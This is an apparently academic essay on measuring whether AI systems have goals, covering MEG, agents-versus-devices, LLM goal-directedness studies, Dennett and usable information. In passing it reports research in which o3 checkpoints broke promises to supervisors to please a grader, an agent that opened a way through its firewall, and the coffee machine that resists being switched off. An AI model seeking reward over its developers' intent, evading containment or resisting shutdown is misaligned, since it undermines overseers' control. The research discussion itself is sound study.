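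One experiment replaced a growing share of the best policy's moves with random ones. At 10% random moves, the score was 2.4 nats for the official reward and 26.1 for the best goal that the search could find. At 50% the scores were 0.2 and 2.9, and at 90% both were below 0.1. The scores should fall as moves become more random, but 2.4 is very low, given that the best policy scores 37.8 for the official reward with no random moves. The likely reason is that MEG expects mistakes that lose a lot of reward to be rarer than those that lose little, whereas this policy made both equally often. Under that assumption, a system that keeps stepping off a cliff looks as if it is hardly pursuing the reward. Orseau and colleagues' agents make all mistakes at the same rate, so they would fit this policy much better.

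The other experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. The best policy's score for the official reward fell from 37.8 nats with one square to 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. More policies do well on an easier task, so doing well says less about what a system is aiming for. The search still found goals that scored between 32.1 and 35.4 on the larger targets, because the policy always made for the nearest goal squares, and "it wants those squares in particular" predicts its moves better than the reward it was following. (With one goal square the search found only 34.3, less than the 37.8 of the known reward, so it can miss the best goal.)

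### Beating chance or beating a mechanism

Since MEG compares a goal with random choice, a high score does not contradict a no-goals claim. A thermostat that finds the room too cold half the time and too hot the other half gets the highest possible score for the goal of a comfortable room, 0.69 nats per decision, even though its switching rule predicts just as well. Orseau and colleagues' method compares goal-based predictions with those of devices, so it can detect when a rule without a goal predicts just as well, and it is the only one of the two methods that tests the no-goals claim as stated.

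A low MEG score is more useful to someone making that claim. Random choice is the shortest mechanistic description, so if none of the goals considered predicts better than chance, none of them alone predicts better than the best mechanistic description. MEG also errs in favour of goals, because it does not count the bits needed to state a utility function. However, a goal might help only in combination with a mechanistic rule, as when a chess player's habits disguise what the player is trying to do. A low score also does not rule out goals about things that nobody thought to measure, a limitation that MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge.

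MEG also requires the researcher to be able to run other policies in the system's surroundings, and MEG's developers warn that the calculation may be unmanageable outside small worlds. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the surroundings often contain other agents. If two mice compete for a piece of cheese and one walks away, it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To predict its moves from its goal, we would have to model what it expects the other mouse to do, which depends on what the other mouse expects of it. The computation required by known methods grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

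### From mazes to language models

Nobody can list all the policies open to a large language model, so researchers who want to measure its goals have had to simplify. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says mathematicians have yet to supply precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" that could be used for measurement.

*Math for AI safety* points out that researchers can still measure a model's time horizon, the difficulty of the hardest tasks at which it succeeds about half the time. This tracks how capable the model is as an agent without defining what a goal is. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) proposes an index that scores a system on purpose, foresight, volition, coherence and commitment over time, and leaves further validation to later work. A high score would not in itself show that assuming the system has a goal helps predict what it does.

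*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares two ways of producing a policy. The first picks a policy at random, and the second picks a reward function at random and finds a policy that does well on it. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the second procedure divided by its probability under the first. Both probabilities are hard to calculate, but one can generate many policies each way, in equal numbers, train a classifier to tell them apart, and estimate the ratio from its output. If the classifier assigns a 90% probability that a policy came from the second procedure, the estimated ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9.

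In small artificial worlds with ten states and four actions, the feature that best distinguished policies made for a reward from random ones was whether the policy ever chose to stay where it was. Policies made for a reward tended to avoid staying. The random policies stand in for Orseau and colleagues' devices. Xu and Rivera call them a rough approximation, and they are a very rough one. Each world allows about a million policies, all equally likely, so the baseline is again chance, and "always take the first action" is no more likely than any other policy, despite being simple.

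They changed the question further for language models. They trained copies of Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta, on mathematics problems, giving some copies feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word) and others feedback on only one or ten tokens chosen at random. They meant the sparse feedback to resemble a rare reward, which favours policies that plan ahead. A classifier given the models' internal activity could rank new copies, trained on a different set of problems, by how sparse their feedback had been, so the type of feedback leaves a recognisable trace. Whether that trace relates to goals depends on the analogy between sparse feedback and rare rewards, since nobody used a goal to predict what the models would write.

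Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with a problem that affects any measure based on success, which is that a model may fail because it lacks the ability. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

In one of their tasks, a model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with an inaccurate instrument as many times as it chooses. Block heights are spread evenly between 5 and 10 cm, so with four blocks a random pair averages 15 cm and the best pair 17 cm. Suppose a model's measurements, when measuring is its only job, are accurate enough to pick pairs averaging 16.8 cm, but its towers average 16.2 cm. Its towers gain 1.2 cm over a random pair, and its measurements would allow a gain of 1.8 cm, so its score would be 1.2/1.8,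 or 0.67.

The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. Most did not use their full ability. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about them.

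A low score is weak evidence that a model has no goals. Everitt and colleagues measure only the goal given in the prompt, and they note that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early might be pursuing one of those aims instead. A high score doesn't rule out that a mechanistic description would have predicted the towers equally well, because the scale starts at random performance.

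### Adding beliefs to goals

A goal predicts behaviour only together with beliefs, and several studies from 2026 try to identify a model's beliefs as well as its goals.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, move through fully visible grids to a goal square. On average, a perfect player might have made about 87% of its moves. That share fell from 100% in open grids to two-thirds in the most maze-like ones. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. Someone who assumed only that the model wanted to reach the goal square would have mispredicted those moves, and adding an attraction to keys would have improved the predictions.

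They then trained a separate network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, and worked out which moves would be best if the reconstruction were correct. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one. They conclude that many failures come from an imprecise representation of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. The evidence for this is mixed, because the reconstructed grid predicted 82.5% of all moves, fewer than the real grid did. It lost more on the correct moves than it gained on the mistakes. They got a better match than the real grid gives by counting a move as right if it suited any of several likely positions of the model and the goal, but a move is also more likely to meet that standard by chance.

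Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed a model's beliefs to find out which of two goals better predicted its behavior. One goal was to please the automatic grader that scores the model's work during training, and the other was to do what its developers intend. Both goals lead to the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the two preferences are reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

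The models tested were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

These results can be converted into predictive value. The baseline is someone who knows how often a version breaks its promise, averaged over the two copies. Knowing what a copy believes about the grader would reduce this person's uncertainty by about 0.5 bits per decision for the late version, but only 0.02 bits for the earlier one. These figures are the most that "it wants to please the grader" could add to the baseline in this test. By this measure, the goal was about twenty times more useful for predicting the late version than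 the earlier one.

The design also excludes one simple mechanistic explanation. Both sets of documents praise honesty, so a rule such as "reading about honesty makes the model more honest" would predict no difference between the copies. Other mechanistic rules might still predict behavior as well as the goal does, because the experiment compares one goal with another, not with the best goal-free description.

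The study of large models that comes closest to that comparison is about beliefs, and the prompt gives the model its goal. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models about 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. Each model answered 16 questions about every case. Some asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet.

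Smolin and Wilder then tried to predict some of a model's answers from its other answers, using a single number between 0 and 1 that they interpret as the model's degree of belief that something is true. The higher the number, the more likely the model should be to act as if it were true. How high the number has to be depends on the instructions. For example, a bet that wins two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't is worth taking when the event's probability is above a third. The same threshold applies to a medical test when a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm.

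For the most capable models, including versions of GPT-5.6, the method put two answers in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time, where chance would be 50%. It still worked when fitted to two of the areas and applied to the third, or to a way of posing the decision that was not used in the fitting. Weaker models were much less predictable. Many of them acted only at a higher probability when the same choice was posed as a bet.

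Smolin and Wilder also tried more flexible descriptions, one with two hidden numbers instead of one and another that allowed more complicated links between the number and the answers. Neither predicted detectably better, which is evidence that these alternatives add little to the simple description. A comparison with chance could not show this. But saying that the model "answers yes when this number passes the threshold in the instructions" gives the same predictions as saying that it wants the best expected payoff, without mentioning a desire.

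## If a network can simply be run, can goals ever help predict it?

Any goal attribution has to compete with a goal-free predictor that nobody needs to discover, which is the network itself. This seems to settle the matter for every network at once:

1. Anyone who has a network's weights can run it on an input and get its exact output.
2. No other method can improve on an exact prediction.
3. A system has no goals if attributing goals to it adds no predictive power.

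If goals never help predict a network because it can simply be run, then no network has goals, not even one that beats every human chess player. The no-goals claim would be true but worthless, because it would apply to every network. Alibaba could make it about the agent that opened a way through its firewall as correctly as LawZero could make it about the Scientist AI.

Even when a network's output is partly random, goals cannot predict it better than a copy of the network can. Many language models pick each word at random according to a list of probabilities, so a copy may produce a different sentence from the original. But the copy gives the exact probabilities, and no description can have a lower average surprise unless it includes the random numbers.

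### Nozick's Martians

Dennett answered a version of this argument about people, which he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians know physics so well that they can predict everything we do from the motions of particles. They see Wall Street as particles rather than brokers and bids, but they can calculate days ahead what ink marks will appear on the tape that records the closing Dow Jones average. They no more need the intentional stance to predict us than an engineer needs it to predict a thermostat. So it seems that, from their point of view, we have no beliefs or desires.

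Dennett replies that these Martians would be missing something objective. When they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, they predict exactly how the broker's fingers will move on the dial and how the vocal cords will vibrate. But they don't notice that countless other ways of ordering the shares would have had the same effect on the market, such as dialling with another finger, wording the order differently or having another broker place it. Dennett compares them to someone who doesn't realise that a variety of devices would work in a spark plug's socket, and so doesn't understand the engine.

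He then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. Her side of the call suggests that someone dear to her is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks for a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating many events the human knows nothing about, such as the braking that prevents a collision at a junction five miles away. The human's success would look like magic to the Martian.

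A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford objected that the Martian could calculate the human's prediction too, since the human is also made of particles. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that the prediction came true, because the human had so little of the information the Martian needed. McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, point out that a rock would be just as baffling. A person who sees that a slope has nothing for a rock to catch on can predict that the rock will cross a line painted halfway down, while a Martian who can only calculate forwards has to work out every bounce. Yet nobody supposes that the rock wants to reach the bottom. The contest therefore shows that a shortcut to the right prediction exists, but not that every such shortcut involves beliefs and desires.

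Nobody can predict a stockbroker from physics as the imaginary Martians do, but anyone who has a network's weights can predict its output by running it, without knowing any physics. The comparison also suggests a flaw in the argument. Suppose someone could make an exact duplicate of the stockbroker and put it in an identical office a minute ahead of time. The duplicate's order would perfectly predict the broker's, but nobody would conclude that the broker had never wanted the shares. If being able to run a copy showed that a network has no goals, being able to copy people would show the same about them.

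List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, would reject the third premise. For List, successful intentional explanations are evidence that a system is an agent, but they don't make it one, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't give them the ability. Describing a system's algorithm doesn't show that the system isn't an agent, any more than describing a person's neurons shows that the person isn't one. On this view, a network could have goals even if nobody ever needed them to predict it. This position is coherent, but it gives up the predictive test. Anyone who wants to keep the test has to find something that goals can still do when the network can simply be run.

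### The price of an exact copy

The Martians need a great deal of computation to predict so accurately. Anyone can predict that a person will duck when someone throws a brick, but Dennett says it will always be intractable to trace the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from the eye to the muscles. The second premise leaves this out because it is only about how often a prediction is wrong, whereas the predictive gain also depends on the length of each description and excludes any that need too much computation.

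Suppose the chess network from the earlier example has ten million weights of eight bits each. An exact copy leaves no surprise but takes 80 million bits to write down. "It wants to win" takes 200 bits and leaves about 2.6 bits of surprise per move. The goal therefore has the lower total of description and surprise until the network has made about 31 million moves, which is roughly 770,000 games. After that, the copy has the lower total, and adding the goal to it would only make it longer. A network that played a thousand half-hour games at a time would reach that point in just over two weeks.

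An exact description of the network can also be much shorter than its weights. Suppose the training program and the random numbers it started from take up 800,000 bits. Repeating the training exactly produces the same network, and after about 310,000 moves this recipe describes the moves in fewer bits than the goal does. Only a limit on computation can exclude the recipe, because using it requires repeating the whole training run.

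A limit on computation would have to be very strict to rule out running the network. If the network uses each weight once per move, running it takes about 20 million multiplications and additions, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Nobody can do that in their head, so a player at the board still gains from assuming that the network wants to win. Someone with a laptop and the weights gains nothing from that assumption if they only want to know the next move. The computation needed for exact prediction is therefore a good reason to attribute goals to people, but a weaker reason to attribute them to networks.

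### What different networks have in common

A copy of one network is not much help in predicting another. If a thousand developers each train a chess network from different random weights, describing them all exactly takes a thousand files, or 80 billion bits at the size above. The description "they want to win" still takes 200 bits, and it also applies to the next chess network somebody trains. Networks with different weights can all play to win, just as brokers can order the same shares in different ways.

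A goal can also help predict how a model will respond to different wordings of a request. Dennett gives the example of a restaurant with a sign reading "Free Lunch". The size of the crowd it draws depends much more on what the sign means to passers-by than on its colour or lettering. People could likewise ask a language model for the cheapest flight in thousands of different sentences. Someone who correctly supposes that the model is trying to find the cheapest flight will know in advance that the answers will agree, whereas someone who runs the model on each sentence will learn this only afterwards. Here, though, one copy of the weights is enough for all the sentences, so predicting from the goal saves only computation.

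The networks may also share a mechanism. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way to estimate whether two networks carry out a task by the same procedure, without first describing the procedure. If a thousand chess networks shared one short procedure, a description of it would cover them all, just as the goal does. We would then have to compare that description with the goal for length and accuracy, as we would for a single network.

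So if the predictor can run a particular network, the stockbroker's order does not refute the claim that the network has no goals. But it does count against extending that claim to chess networks in general, because nobody can run the ones that don't exist yet.

### Predicting without the inputs

Predicting what a network will do tomorrow by running it requires knowing tomorrow's inputs. The weights determine what a chess network will do in any given position, but not which positions its opponent will create. Someone who knows that the network plays well and wants to win can still predict that it will beat a beginner, without predicting any of the moves. The human in Dennett's contest likewise predicted the car's arrival without knowing anything about the traffic.

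According to *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, people attribute goals to an agent to predict what it will do in new circumstances. The standard example is a machine that has to fetch coffee. It will try to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. This prediction doesn't require knowing who will reach for the switch, or when.

McGregor and Chrisley show how to reason backwards from an outcome in this way without assuming anything about minds. In their thought experiment, a ball rolls down a rugged slope and drops from one of two chutes 10 centimetres apart. A small blob on the floor ends up under the correct chute within five seconds in more than 90% of trials, and it never exceeds a certain speed. A scientist who doesn't know how the blob works, but knows which chute the ball will drop from, can work out roughly where the blob must be after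 three seconds to arrive in time. If its top speed were 2 centimetres a second, for example, it would have to be within 4 centimetres of that chute, and so already closer to it than to the other.

People who have the weights can try to simulate the missing inputs. For example, they can run the chess network against a thousand simulated beginners and count its wins. If the simulated beginners play like real ones, this predicts the result as well as the goal does. Goals therefore help only when the predictor knows enough about the surroundings to tell what the network could achieve, but too little to generate the inputs it will receive. This is common. Someone can predict that a delivery robot will reach the loading bay while knowing little more than that there is a way through, but they would need every camera image along the route to simulate its journey.

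Anyone who claims that a network has no goals therefore has to specify what the predictor knows about the inputs. The formula for predictive gain assumes that the predictor is given each input before predicting the output. That works for a system like the Scientist AI, which answers one question at a time, but less well for an agent, because an agent's actions affect what it encounters next, and people mostly want to know what those actions will lead to.

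### Short accounts of a mechanism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's weights and internal activity to work out the steps it carries out. A short account of those steps is a stronger alternative to a goal than a copy of the weights is, because it may allow accurate predictions with little computation.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) obtained such accounts by training small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance good. They call what remains a circuit.

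In one task, the model has to finish a Python list, which starts with an opening square bracket and ends with a closing one. A list that ends inside another list needs two closing brackets. It is natural to say that the model is trying to close the brackets correctly. The circuit for this task has only seven nodes, which are single values inside the network, and four connections. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and produces two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

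The goal and the circuit give the same prediction for a short list but different ones for a long list, because the circuit averages over the tokens and more tokens dilute the signal. Two opening brackets average 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Someone who knows the circuit can therefore predict that the model will close a long nested list as if it were a simple one, and Gao and colleagues found that it does. They also got the model to close a simple list twice by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. Assuming that the model is trying to close the brackets correctly gives the wrong prediction in both cases. Ordinary models of similar ability also made errors on long lists. For this task, the description of the circuit is nearly as short as the goal and more accurate, so the goal has no predictive gain.

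Large networks are much harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to interpret the most advanced models fully with this method. In the follow-up study *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), researchers could explain a large fraction of the individual weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative. That limits its use as a baseline, because a description can be compared with a goal in bits only if it gives probabilities for outputs, and knowing that some part of a network detects quotation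 marks doesn't provide them.

Understanding a mechanism can also reveal a goal. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly worked out how a network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them. They found that parts of the network, which they call path channels, record the direction in which a box or the player will leave each square. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps. If two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other.

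To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what 37 randomly chosen path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the network's success rate fell by 41.3%. Doing the same to the 37 channels that do not store paths lowered the rate by 10.5%. They found similar mechanisms in four other networks they had trained independently.

The easiest way to use this account is to look for a route from each box to a target and predict that the network will follow it. That is a goal-based prediction, because we infer the moves from the outcome they would bring about. Knowing the mechanism makes the prediction more accurate. Training penalised the network for every step, so someone who knew only the reward would expect it always to take the shortest route. Instead, it takes whichever route connects a box to a target first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it choose the longer of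 two routes.

### Churchland's challenge

If short mechanistic accounts can make goals unnecessary, it seems a network could lose its goals just because somebody understood it better. The philosopher Paul Churchland expected something similar to happen to people. He agreed that talk of beliefs and desires predicts behaviour very well, but thought neuroscience would find a pattern so clearly superior that everyone would abandon such talk, except perhaps in daily life.

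Dennett replied that this might happen, but that Churchland had only a hunch that it would. A complete description of the brain is bound to predict some behaviour that beliefs and desires miss, but it would be close to a bit map and too cumbersome for almost anyone to want to use. For Churchland to be right, neuroscience would have to find a manageable description that is better than beliefs and desires. Dennett thought this was possible, and offered to discuss the odds with anyone who wanted to bet on it.

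A list of weights is as cumbersome to read as a list of neurons, though far easier to run. The bracket circuit, however, is both short and accurate, so Churchland would have been right about that one task. He is also more likely to be right about networks than about brains, because researchers can read every weight, change any of them and rerun the network as often as they like.

Nothing in the model changed when Gao and colleagues found the circuit, so it would be strange to say that the model had the goal of closing brackets until 2025 and then lost it. Dennett holds that a pattern is real whether or not anyone has found it. We can treat mechanistic descriptions the same way and compare goals against the best manageable description that exists, even if no one has found it yet. On this view, the discovery showed that the goal was never needed to predict the model on this task. But this makes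 it harder to be sure that any network has a goal, since someone may yet find a better mechanistic description.

Dennett's criteria conflict in such cases. In *Real Patterns*, a description only has to be more efficient than the bit map, and one that mentions a goal can meet that standard even when a mechanistic rule does better. So in the chess example, "it wants to win" still describes a real pattern in the network's play after someone finds the rule about its habits. But if the goal adds nothing to that rule, the network has no goals by the standard Dennett applied to the lectern.

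## Does the answer depend on how capable the predictor is?

Dennett ruled out the lectern as a believer because treating it as one gave people no predictive power they did not already have, but people differ in what they can already predict. Saying that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room comfortable helps people who have never looked inside one predict what it will do, but it doesn't help engineers. Dennett considers the objection that the same is true of more complicated machines. On this view, even the cleverest engineers may find it practically impossible to think about a space probe without describing it as trying to do some things and avoid others, but that may only show that engineers have limits too.

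McCarthy had similarly argued that ascribing beliefs and wants is most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, such as thermostats, but most useful for machines whose structure we know very incompletely. It can help even someone who has a program's complete code, because they may be unable to observe the program's current state, or simulating the program and its surroundings may be a billion times too slow. It can also lead to general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations would establish.

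This suggests that goals matter less as predictors improve, but only once the predictors are strong enough to benefit from a goal.

### Patterns a predictor can miss

In Dennett's hexadecimal example, someone cuts the 900 dots of frame B into groups of four and writes one of sixteen symbols for each group. If black counts as 1, a row without noise begins FFC00FFC00, and the repetition is still easy to see. But each row has 90 dots, which is not a multiple of four, so the groups in the next row start at a different point in the pattern and the row repeats 003FF instead. Noise obscures the pattern more. If it flips one dot in four, three-quarters of the dots survive but only 32% of the symbols do, because a symbol survives only if all four of its dots do. When an F turns into a 7, a human reader can't see that three of the four dots are still right. Anyone who turns the symbols back into dots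 can recover the bars, but someone who doesn't think of this has 225 characters that look random.

A chess network's play could be just as hard to read if it printed each move as a number from an unpublished list. "It wants to win" would be useless to a reader who couldn't tell which number stood for which move. A reader who knew the notation would still need to know chess. Dennett cites the finding that expert players can recall a position from a real game very accurately after a glance but do much worse when the pieces are placed at random, while novices find both boards equally hard to recall.

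Even people who know what to look for cannot find some patterns. In a footnote, Dennett points out that the "random number generator" in most computers is misnamed, because a small subroutine produces the whole series and anyone given a description of it can generate the same digits. The noise in his frames came from such a generator. So if the printing program, the generator and its starting number together take fewer than 900 bits, even frame F has a description shorter than its bit map. Frame F then contains a real pattern by Dennett's definition, although nobody looking at the dots would find it.

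Cryptographers design generators whose output no practical computer can tell from chance. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, prove how such a series looks to a predictor whose computing time can grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. If the generator stretches *k* secret bits into *n* bits of output, a predictor with unlimited computation faces only *k* bits of surprise. The limited predictor faces more than

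*n* − 2 − *n*ε bits,

where ε is the tiny advantage over guessing that a limited test can have. With 256 secret bits and a million bits of output, that is the difference between 256 bits and nearly a million. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but much of modern cryptography assumes that they do.

Suppose the chess network uses such a generator to choose among the six good moves. Someone who has the secret bits and enough computing power can predict every move. Everyone else can at best use the goal to narrow each move down to six options, which leaves 2.6 bits of surprise. If the network also encrypts its moves before printing them, even knowing the goal doesn't help people without the key predict what it prints.

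A predictor who could find a more accurate pattern may still do better with a simpler one. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the dots of a noisy frame. Jones bets on the bars and puts up with the noise. Brown has found a further pattern in the noise and is wrong about only 5% of the dots, but he has to work much harder for each prediction. If Jones is wrong about a quarter of the dots, the bars save 0.19 bits per dot, and Brown's pattern saves 0.71. At even odds and with the best stakes, their money grows at those same rates per bet, so Jones gets rich just as fast as Brown if he bets on a little under four dots for each of Brown's.

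### What a goal adds in Shannon's theory

The American mathematician Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948, and his definitions give the goal no credit at all. Let *X* be the position on the board, *Y* the network's move, and *G* the list of moves that would serve the goal of winning. The conditional entropy H(*Y* | *X*) is the average surprise at the move for someone who knows the position and gives every move its correct probability. The information that the list adds is

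I(*G*; *Y* | *X*) = H(*Y* | *X*) − H(*Y* | *X*, *G*).

If the network always makes the same move in the same position, H(*Y* | *X*) is already zero and can't be reduced. If the network chooses partly at random, H(*Y* | *X*) is greater than zero, but the list still doesn't reduce it. The list depends only on the position, so for any network and any goal, it adds no information in Shannon's sense for someone who already knows the position.

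H(*Y* | *X*) depends on the correct probabilities, however much computation it would take to find them. Shannon's theory would therefore make the no-goals claim true of every network, as the argument about running a copy did.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem using encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's theory, the messages carry a lot of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computation could decrypt them. But they are useless to anyone who can't break the code. Decrypting a message adds no information by Shannon's measure, but it makes the information usable. Similarly, the good moves in a chess position follow from the position, but most people can't see them until someone works them out.

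### Information that a limited predictor can use

Xu and colleagues replace the ideal predictor with a set *V* of prediction rules, which they call a predictive family. Each rule takes an input, or no input, and returns probabilities for the output. The set contains only the rules that a given predictor is able to use. They require that the predictor can always ignore the input, so extra information never does harm. The entropy for this predictor is the average surprise under the best rule in the set:

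Hᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = the minimum over *f* in *V* of the average of −log₂ *f*(*y* | *x*).

The predictive V-information from *X* to *Y* is the amount by which seeing *X* reduces the surprise:

Iᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = Hᵥ(*Y*) − Hᵥ(*Y* | *X*).

When *V* contains every possible rule, these become Shannon's quantities. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also uses a conditional form, which measures what one variable adds for a predictor who already has another. For the list of good moves, it is

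Iᵥ(*G* → *Y* | *X*) = Hᵥ(*Y* | *X*) − Hᵥ(*Y* | *X*, *G*).

This has the same form as Shannon's expression, but it need not be zero.

Consider three people predicting the chess network, which has 30 legal moves in each position and picks evenly among six good ones. The first has the weights and a laptop. The second is a strong player who has no access to the weights but can work out the six good moves. The third knows the rules of chess but can't tell good moves from bad. Assume that nobody has found a useful rule about the network's habits. The average surprise in bits per move is then:

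| Predictor | Without using a goal | Using "it wants to win" | Given a list of the good moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can run the network | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can work out good moves | 4.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Can do neither | 4.9 | 4.9 | 2.6 |

The list contains 2.3 bits of usable information for the third person and none for the other two. The strong player doesn't need it, because Hᵥ(*Y* | *X*) is already calculated with the best rule this player could use, including the rule of working out the good moves. To measure the goal's contribution, we have to compare the best rule in the whole set with the best rule that doesn't use a goal. By this measure, the goal provides 2.3 bits a move to the strong player and nothing to the others. If the first and third people said the network has no goals because goals don't help them predict it, they would be reporting the same number for opposite reasons.

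Xu and colleagues prove that adding rules to the set can never increase the surprise. But the value of a goal is the difference between two surprises, so adding rules can raise or lower it. The value rises when the predictor becomes able to work out what would serve the goal, and falls when the predictor finds a method that does as well without the goal.

In practice, greater skill can also make predictions worse. If a grandmaster assumes that the network will always choose one of the two best moves, a network that picks evenly among the six best will surprise the grandmaster two times out of three. The theorem guarantees only that the grandmaster could predict as well as a weaker player by expecting weaker play. Xu and colleagues also bound the error in estimating V-information from recorded cases. The bound is looser for richer sets of rules, so a more capable predictor may need more cases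 to tell a real pattern from luck.

Assuming that a network has a goal can improve predictions on average but make the prediction of a single move worse. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of V-information for single cases, which is negative when the predictor would have done better without the information. Suppose the network picks a good move 90% of the time. A predictor who assumes the goal and allows for lapses is 2.2 bits less surprised by each good move than one who treats all moves as equally likely, but 3 bits more surprised by each lapse. Someone who sees only the network's blunders could therefore conclude that assuming the goal makes predictions worse.

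### Counting the length of the description

V-information ignores how long a rule is, so a copy of the chess network costs no more than "it wants to win", although one takes 80 million bits and the other 200. Finzi and colleagues count length as well. Among all programs that finish within a time limit *T*, they choose the one that minimises

length of the program in bits + average surprise at the data.

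They call the length of that program the epiplexity of the data, and they call the remaining surprise the time-bounded entropy. Their sum is the same kind of total we used for the predictive gain. In another version, the program sees the inputs and predicts only the outputs, as it would for a network.

The strong player's best description of the chess network's moves includes the 200 bits that state the goal. The length of this description doesn't count the player's knowledge of chess. Someone who knows only the rules can do no better than treat every legal move as equally likely. So the goal is structure in the moves that only the strong player can find.

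*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to programs that simulate market crises. A risk model can learn from the simulated prices because it has to infer their patterns. If it is given the simulator's code, there may be little structure left to learn. Similarly, a network's weights can leave little to learn for a predictor who has enough time to run them. Without that time, the predictor has the same information in Shannon's sense but can't use it.

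Finzi and colleagues trained language models on records of chess games to see how computation affected the structure the models learned. Some models saw the moves of each game followed by the final position, and others saw the final position first. Working out the position from the moves is straightforward, but inferring the moves from the position requires a richer understanding of the board. With little computation, the order made no difference, probably because the models learned only surface statistics. With more computation, the models that saw the position first learned more structure. After further training, they were also much better at judging which side was ahead.

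In another of their experiments, a predictor no longer needs a pattern once it is capable enough. The experiment uses a row of cells, each on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 possible rules. Under one of them, rule 54, the row develops gliders that travel and collide, much like those in the Game of Life. The researchers trained some models to predict the row's state many ticks later directly, and others to write out the states in between.

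With little computation, the models that predicted the answer directly did better. Their epiplexity rose as they received more computation, which suggests that they were learning more kinds of glider and collision. Above a certain level of computation, the models that worked tick by tick suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. These models had probably learned the rule itself, which is much shorter than a catalogue of gliders but takes longer to apply.

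This is evidence only about the way useful patterns appear and disappear as predictors improve, because gliders are not goals. Finzi and colleagues also think such a drop is uncommon, because most natural data do not come from a short rule that a predictor has enough compute to apply. They expect that more computation will usually reveal more structure. A neural network is unusual because people who have its weights already have an exact rule for its behaviour. People who see only its outputs are in the more common position, and goals may become more useful to them as they become more capable.

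### Charging for computation

Orseau and colleagues consider how agents and devices compare when the predictor has unlimited computation. In the ideal version of their method, the devices include every program that predicts outputs from the history of inputs and outputs. One of those programs is a general planner, which they call an interpreter for agents. It takes a description of any goal and computes what an agent with that goal would do.

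Suppose the planner takes *c* bits. Adding the description of a goal to it produces a device that makes exactly the same predictions as the corresponding agent. The surprise is the same, so

total for the best device ≤ total for the best agent + *c*.

The invariance theorem says that changing the language in which we write descriptions changes their shortest length by at most a fixed number of bits, *c*. A description of the network as an agent can therefore never be more than *c* bits shorter than one without goals, however long we observe the network.

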